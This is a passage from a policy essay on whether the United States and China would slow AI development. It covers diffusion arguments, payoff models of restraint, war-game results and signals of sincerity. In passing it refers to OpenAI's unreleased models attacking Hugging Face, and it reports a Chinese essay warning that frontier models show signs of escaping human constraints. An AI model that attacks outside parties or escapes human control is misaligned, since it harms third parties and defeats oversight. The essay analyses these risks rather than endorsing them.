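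IFP makes the clearest appeal to diffusion. One of its five criteria for safety policy is to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible and ideally to speed it up. IFP also wants to extend the American lead at the frontier because a lead gives the United States more time to manage the risks, and seven of its 23 recommendations are about doing so. It sees diffusion as a better use of resources that would otherwise go into dangerous research.

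At the signing of the accord, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came close to another diffusion argument, that safety helps AI spread: "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." The argument is plausible for conspicuous accidents but weak for ones that few people notice. His statement was also convenient for a chipmaker, since the accord doesn't limit anyone's purchases.

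None of the officials and executives prominent in the debate seems to have made Arbel and Tokson's argument that a country can slow down because being first brings so little. This is politically understandable, because convincing Bessent that the lead hardly matters would require changing his view of the whole contest, while convincing him that pacing will preserve the lead would not. But an argument that depends on preserving the lead justifies restraint only until China draws level.

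### Is restraint lopsided?

One objection is that safety restraint would mainly hurt the United States, which leads in models, whereas Chinese policymakers, as Chan told Congress, care more about putting AI to use. Slowing frontier development would give up the American lead and leave China free to keep adopting AI.

How unequally a joint limit affects the United States and China depends on its design. Suppose Chinese models are half a year behind, and that after five years 40% of China's economy uses AI, against 30% of America's. Suppose also that better models raise the gain per user by one percentage point a year in both countries. If both stop improving their models for a year, the American lead stays at half a year, but the United States loses 0.3 points of output and China loses 0.4, because more Chinese users go without the improvement. If the agreement instead sets a ceiling on capability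 at the American level, Chinese companies can keep improving their models for six months until they reach it. China then loses only 0.2 points, and the American lead disappears. A limit on the pace of improvement is therefore much easier for Washington to accept than a ceiling, while Beijing would presumably prefer the ceiling.

The objection is stronger if the United States slows down alone. *America First*, a newsletter article by mtslive, replies that followers might slow down too. Chinese open models owe part of their progress to American ones, through distillation and copied methods, and the article cites the AI researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of where that progress came from. If American labs started half a year ahead and ran at half speed for a year, Chinese labs that kept their old pace would draw level. But if 60% of Chinese progress came from following American work, Chinese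 labs would slow to 70% of their old pace and finish the year still about four months behind. The article admits that all this is speculation, and the 60% here is only an illustration.

It also suggests that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress nearly as much. That would protect the lead but defeat much of the purpose of pacing, because unreleased models attacked Hugging Face and the signers of the employees' statement are worried about research inside the companies.

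Abiri calls the belief that countries must drop safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says it needs three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down enough to matter, and that winning the race makes a country safer on balance. He rejects all three. Against the first, he cites the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. Some of his evidence is in Arena percentages, which are a poor measure, but the lag in months supports him well enough. If a lead lasts only months, he argues, a country that gives up its safeguards accepts lasting risks for a temporary advantage. Against the third, he argues that racing spreads dangerous capabilities sooner because rivals copy them.

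Abiri's case against the second assumption is his weakest. He cites environmental rules that prompted innovation, and a British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision and cut the time to authorisation by 40%. These examples show that some rules help some industries, but they are weak evidence about a speed limit on AI development, which is meant to slow companies down. Abiri is mainly defending measures like licensing, audits and disclosure. He doesn't need to show that regulation helps innovation to defend those, because they would cost little if Astral Codex Ten's figures are roughly right.

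Astral Codex Ten accepts that the race matters but argues that safety rules would barely reduce the American lead. Rules that added two per cent to training costs would cut a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. Selling China advanced chips freely would have cut it to about twofold, according to an IFP calculation that the article cites. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, the chip sales would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months and the safety rules by less than a week. Anyone who opposes the rules to protect the lead should therefore worry far more about the chip sales, yet some of the loudest opponents, including David Sacks, wanted to relax export controls. The article adds that safety rules might help protect the lead, since secure data centres contain dangerous AI and also keep out Chinese spies.

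These replies work best against the claim that audits and testing will lose the race. They are weaker against objections to real speed limits, which would delay frontier development by months. But if the objectors are right that America uses AI less widely than China does, a slower frontier would reduce American output by less than if adoption were wider, because fewer Americans use the models that would have improved. On the diffusion view, America would fall behind in frontier development, which matters less for productivity than adoption does. Rules like Colorado's would do more damage because they hold back adoption, where the objectors say America is already behind.

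That reply covers only output. American AI companies would lose revenue if foreign customers moved to better Chinese models, and the loss would come quickly because customers can switch easily. The reply's bigger omission is hacking, where the United States leads by only about half a year and small teams can use a new model immediately. If American companies alone slowed down for longer than that, Chinese agencies could have the better hacking tool, and widespread use of AI by American firms would not protect against it. Under IFP's criteria, a policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious countries in this way. A speed limit can meet that criterion only if there is some way to check that the other country is slowing too, and Singer describes the science of such verification as "nascent".

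## Whether governments and companies would race less

The diffusion view can make states race less only if their officials believe it. Governments sometimes leave a race when they stop believing that winning is worth much. In the 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union and an Anglo-French partnership all set out to build a supersonic airliner. Congress ended the American programme in March 1971, although both rival aircraft were already flying and supporters warned that the country would lose its lead in aviation. Only the British and French national airlines bought Concorde, and Boeing went on to dominate the market with slower jets. But the decision was easy for Congress because voters disliked the noise and the cost, and nobody thought that the first country with a supersonic airliner could dominate the others.

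### What each government has to know about the other

A government that was certain that being first at the frontier brought very little would hold back whatever its rival did, because racing wouldn't be worth the danger. Hardly any government is that certain. One that mostly believes in diffusion, but suspects that a frontier lead might be decisive, will want to hold back only if its rival does too.

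Suppose such a government values joint restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, racing together at 1 and holding back alone at 0. If *q* is the chance that its rival holds back, its expected payoff is 3*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better when *q* is above one half. If the government thinks the prize is bigger and values racing alone at 2.5, *q* has to be above two thirds.

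A government that expects less from winning the race needs less trust that its rival will hold back, but it still needs some. Two governments could both privately hold the diffusion view and still end up racing if each put the chance of the other holding back at 40%.

### When only one government believes in diffusion

If Country A expects a decisive advantage and Country B expects slow diffusion, A races. B invests in adoption if it is very sure of its view, and otherwise also races, as insurance. Either way, A's belief determines how fast the frontier advances.

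A will also try to work out why B seems calm. B may sincerely believe in diffusion, it may want to race but lack the chips, or it may be racing in secret. In a simple example, A considers only the first and last explanations and starts out thinking them equally likely. A sincere B would stress practical applications in its speeches and plans 90% of the time. A secretive B might do so 80% of the time, because it wants to look calm. After seeing speeches and plans with this emphasis, A should be 53% confident that B is sincere, up from 50%.

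Even if A were fully confident that B wasn't racing, it might not slow down. If A races because it fears coming second, it can relax. If A wants to dominate, B's restraint is an opportunity to do so. And if A thinks B has failed to notice what is at stake, it may hurry to finish before B notices.

Something like this happened with the atomic bomb. In 1942 German officials decided against trying to build one on an industrial scale, but the Americans went on fearing a German bomb. They got good evidence against one only in late 1944, when an intelligence team following the troops into Strasbourg found a German physicist's papers. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project soon after he heard that Germany had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. The United States was still fighting Japan and by then had other reasons to want the bomb.

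### What American officials believe

Belief in a decisive advantage influenced American policy before the second Trump administration. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in Washington after ChatGPT appeared: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Officials under President Biden concluded that the United States had to slow China down by restricting its chip supply.

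Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead is the clearest recent statement of this belief. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Trump told the United Nations that he would encourage AI instead of reining it in (Stan 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*).

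It is unclear how much of this reflects a belief about AGI. "Winning" can also mean market share, as it did for Sacks, and an official who only wanted to please investors or look tough on China would say much the same. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* quotes Trump's boast that "We are leading China by a lot", which could even be an argument for taking more time over safety. Chip policy is inconsistent too. Washington agreed to sell China H200s, but by November analysts were warning that new American curbs on AI chips could strain relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

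### China: conviction or scarce chips

Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026) describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, and attributes this to limits on the industry and Beijing's own policy.

Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. The gap between individual labs can be much wider than the gap between the two countries. A company that can't do the largest training runs has good reason to praise cheap, useful models.

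An article in American Affairs asks American readers to consider that the Chinese state's emphasis on AI applications is sincere, rather than a way of settling for second best. China's 2017 national AI plan gives this some support, because it set targets for the industries that would use AI, and it came five years before the United States imposed broad controls on advanced chips. But the same plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so Beijing also considered the frontier important.

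Both explanations predict the same behaviour for now, but they differ over what China would do with plenty of chips. American officials can't rely on a Chinese policy that a few large shipments might change. The export controls make the question harder to resolve, because Washington can't find out what China would do without a chip shortage while the controls maintain one.

Chinese companies are already moving towards the race to build frontier AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.3, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post's author thinks Chinese companies increasingly expect AGI but not superintelligence. If so, they may think less is at stake in coming first than Aschenbrenner does.

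### How Beijing hears calls to slow down

In September, the state-run newspaper Global Times interviewed Chinese experts about the American debate over pacing AI development. The experts in Qi's report say that the companies asking for a slowdown and the officials refusing one both want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

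A state newspaper chose these experts, but their suspicion has some basis. Amodei's essay also asked for tighter chip controls on China, and his promise to preserve the American lead makes the proposal easier to accept in Washington but harder in Beijing. Arguing from diffusion that neither country needs the lead very much would avoid this problem.

Chinese officials worry about losing control of AI. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay under the name Qing Yuan on the challenges of governing AI globally. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

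The essay doesn't call for a slowdown. It blames repeated rounds of export controls for destroying the trust needed for joint risk assessment and limits on military AI. A follow-up on *Qiushi*'s website calls for firm red lines on safety, but also for room for industry to experiment. In July, a commentary on the same site about the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face had concluded that the answer was certainly not to refuse to develop AI. It blamed the accident partly on America's market-led approach. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026), the columnist John Rapley imagines Xi Jinping giving Trump a similar answer: if your AI is getting out of control, do something about it.

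The *Qiushi* essay could push Chinese policy toward restraint or toward racing. Fear of losing control is a reason for restraint. But an intelligence explosion would also turn a small lead into a large one, so an official who takes the essay seriously has less reason to believe in slow diffusion. The effect on policy may depend more on which of these two points Chinese leaders focus on than on whether they accept the warning.

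### War games in which both sides want to win

"Intelligence Rising" is a tabletop exercise in which people act out an AI race. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), three of the exercise's designers reflect on 43 games they ran between 2020 and 2024.

Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each two-year turn, a team takes up to two policy actions and divides its researchers between projects, secretly if it likes. The facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys it, another dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

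In "quite a few games" the side that was behind in the race attacked to stop the leader from finishing, and in a few games someone used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the more recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly for their computing power. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when one did, at least one team usually cheated. In one typical pattern, global stability fell from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

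No team delayed deploying the final technology because of safety worries, although the facilitator gave nearly all of them the choice. But in games where players paused earlier, before anyone had AGI, the pause often prevented a catastrophe. This suggests that restraint is easier before the final technology is within reach.

These results are weak evidence about how often a real race would end in war. The facilitators give most of the frequencies in words, from memory and from written records of only 17 games. They also designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. Most of the games took place in Britain or the United States, or online, so people from Western countries probably played most of the Chinese leaders. Many players worked on AI risk or were training to. Players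 also know when a game is about to end, so cheating in the last turn has few consequences for them.

The game's main limit as a test of the diffusion view is that all the players believe the winner will transform the world. They behave much as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would expect, but the game can't show how they would behave if they thought winning brought only a few months' advantage. The designers could test this by telling some teams that the leader's gains will spread to everyone within a year, and comparing how often those teams and the others attack.

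### Companies have their own race

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and one among a few companies. A change of mind in Washington or Beijing would affect the second race only indirectly.

Suppose businesses spend $100 billion a year on AI models, and one American company gets ahead of another for four months and takes a tenth of the market during that time. It earns about $3.3 billion extra. The country gains only from the slightly better model, because most of that revenue has moved from one American company to another.

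Companies also compete for investors and staff. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, according to *AI #195* (Zvi, 2026), and shareholders who paid for rapid growth will not welcome a slower schedule. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that top researchers prefer to work with other top researchers at the labs making the most exciting advances, so a company that slows down may lose the people it needs to catch up. In their games, companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but neglected it themselves as the end approached.

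Staff can also push the other way, as employees did in their statement on pacing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in his newsletter that people from the smaller labs Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence had signed it too.

A government that believed diffusion mattered more than leading at the frontier could regulate AI companies without fearing that it would lose to China. This is probably the most important way the view could slow the companies down. But officials who think the frontier matters little may not bother to regulate it, and a race among companies can be dangerous even if it doesn't determine which country comes out ahead.

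### Race talk and real rivalry

Some researchers think that talk of an AI race helps cause one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish the dangers of the talk, of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They argue that the talk alone can do harm because it makes countries feel insecure and makes safety harder to discuss. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there was little evidence of an all-out Chinese government effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American leaders who act on the belief that China is making one could cause such a race.

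One objection is that the rivalry doesn't depend on the word "race". Without it, the United States and China would still disagree about Taiwan, restrict each other's trade and break into each other's networks, and companies would still compete for customers. If American officials stopped saying "race" but kept the export controls on chips, the Chinese government would have little reason to feel safer.

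Evidence alone may not change officials' minds. Liu and Widder compared how the US and China interpreted DeepSeek's use of reduced-capability Nvidia chips to train its model. A US House committee saw a gap in export controls, while China's state news agency, Xinhua, saw proof that the controls don't work. Each government found support for what it already thought, and both remained interested in building more computing power.

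Words probably matter most when one government is trying to judge what the other wants. A cautious reader in Beijing might conclude from the Trump administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence", that Washington was now openly racing for it. At least one Chinese scholar read it differently. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jiang Yuhao argued that the new name doesn't change the real problem, which is that heavy spending on AI has not raised productivity much outside the technology sector. That is close to the diffusion view, although one scholar's article is weak evidence of what China's leaders think.

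### Making a belief in diffusion credible

A signal of calm is convincing only if a government that was secretly racing would be unlikely to send it. The table extends the example of Countries A and B. Country A again starts at 50% and sees only one of the signals. The percentages are illustrative.

| What B does | Chance if B is sincere | Chance if B is racing secretly | A's confidence that B is sincere |
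|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses applications in speeches and plans | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Lets anyone download its best models | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Admits foreign inspectors to its largest data centres | 50% | 5% | 91% |

China's adoption targets are weak evidence that it isn't racing for AGI, since a country in that race would also want its factories to use AI. The publication of so many strong Chinese models is better evidence, because a government that expected AI to give it a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let its rivals have the technology. But companies publish these models largely to win users, and a secret project could be withholding a better one. If Chinese labs stopped publishing their best models as the models became more powerful, that would be a worrying sign.

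American chip sales to China were a similar signal from Washington, and the new curbs on those sales weaken it. Inspections would be the most convincing signal, but no government has offered them, and inspectors checking whether anyone was racing might also learn how to build better models.

The United States and China learn the least about each other from the agreements that are easiest to reach. *Qiushi*'s follow-up article suggests building trust first on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, but a government that was secretly racing would cooperate on all of these too. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The rule is sensible, but neither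 country can see inside the other's command centres to check that it is followed. That week Trump also opposed global AI regulation while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

An agreement between rivals could also reduce the fear of coming second, even if neither side believes in diffusion. After years of running their games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a good outcome often requires an agreement that whoever wins will leave the other side's government and way of life alone. A country with that guarantee would have less to lose by coming second. But a winner with a decisive advantage could break its promise, so they think the limits would have to be built into the AI systems themselves, and each side would have to be able to check the other's systems.

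Even a credible belief in diffusion would do little to reduce military competition, because the same general-purpose model may both write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in a foreign power grid. Beijing could be fully convinced that Washington believes in diffusion and still decide that it can't let its own labs fall further behind.
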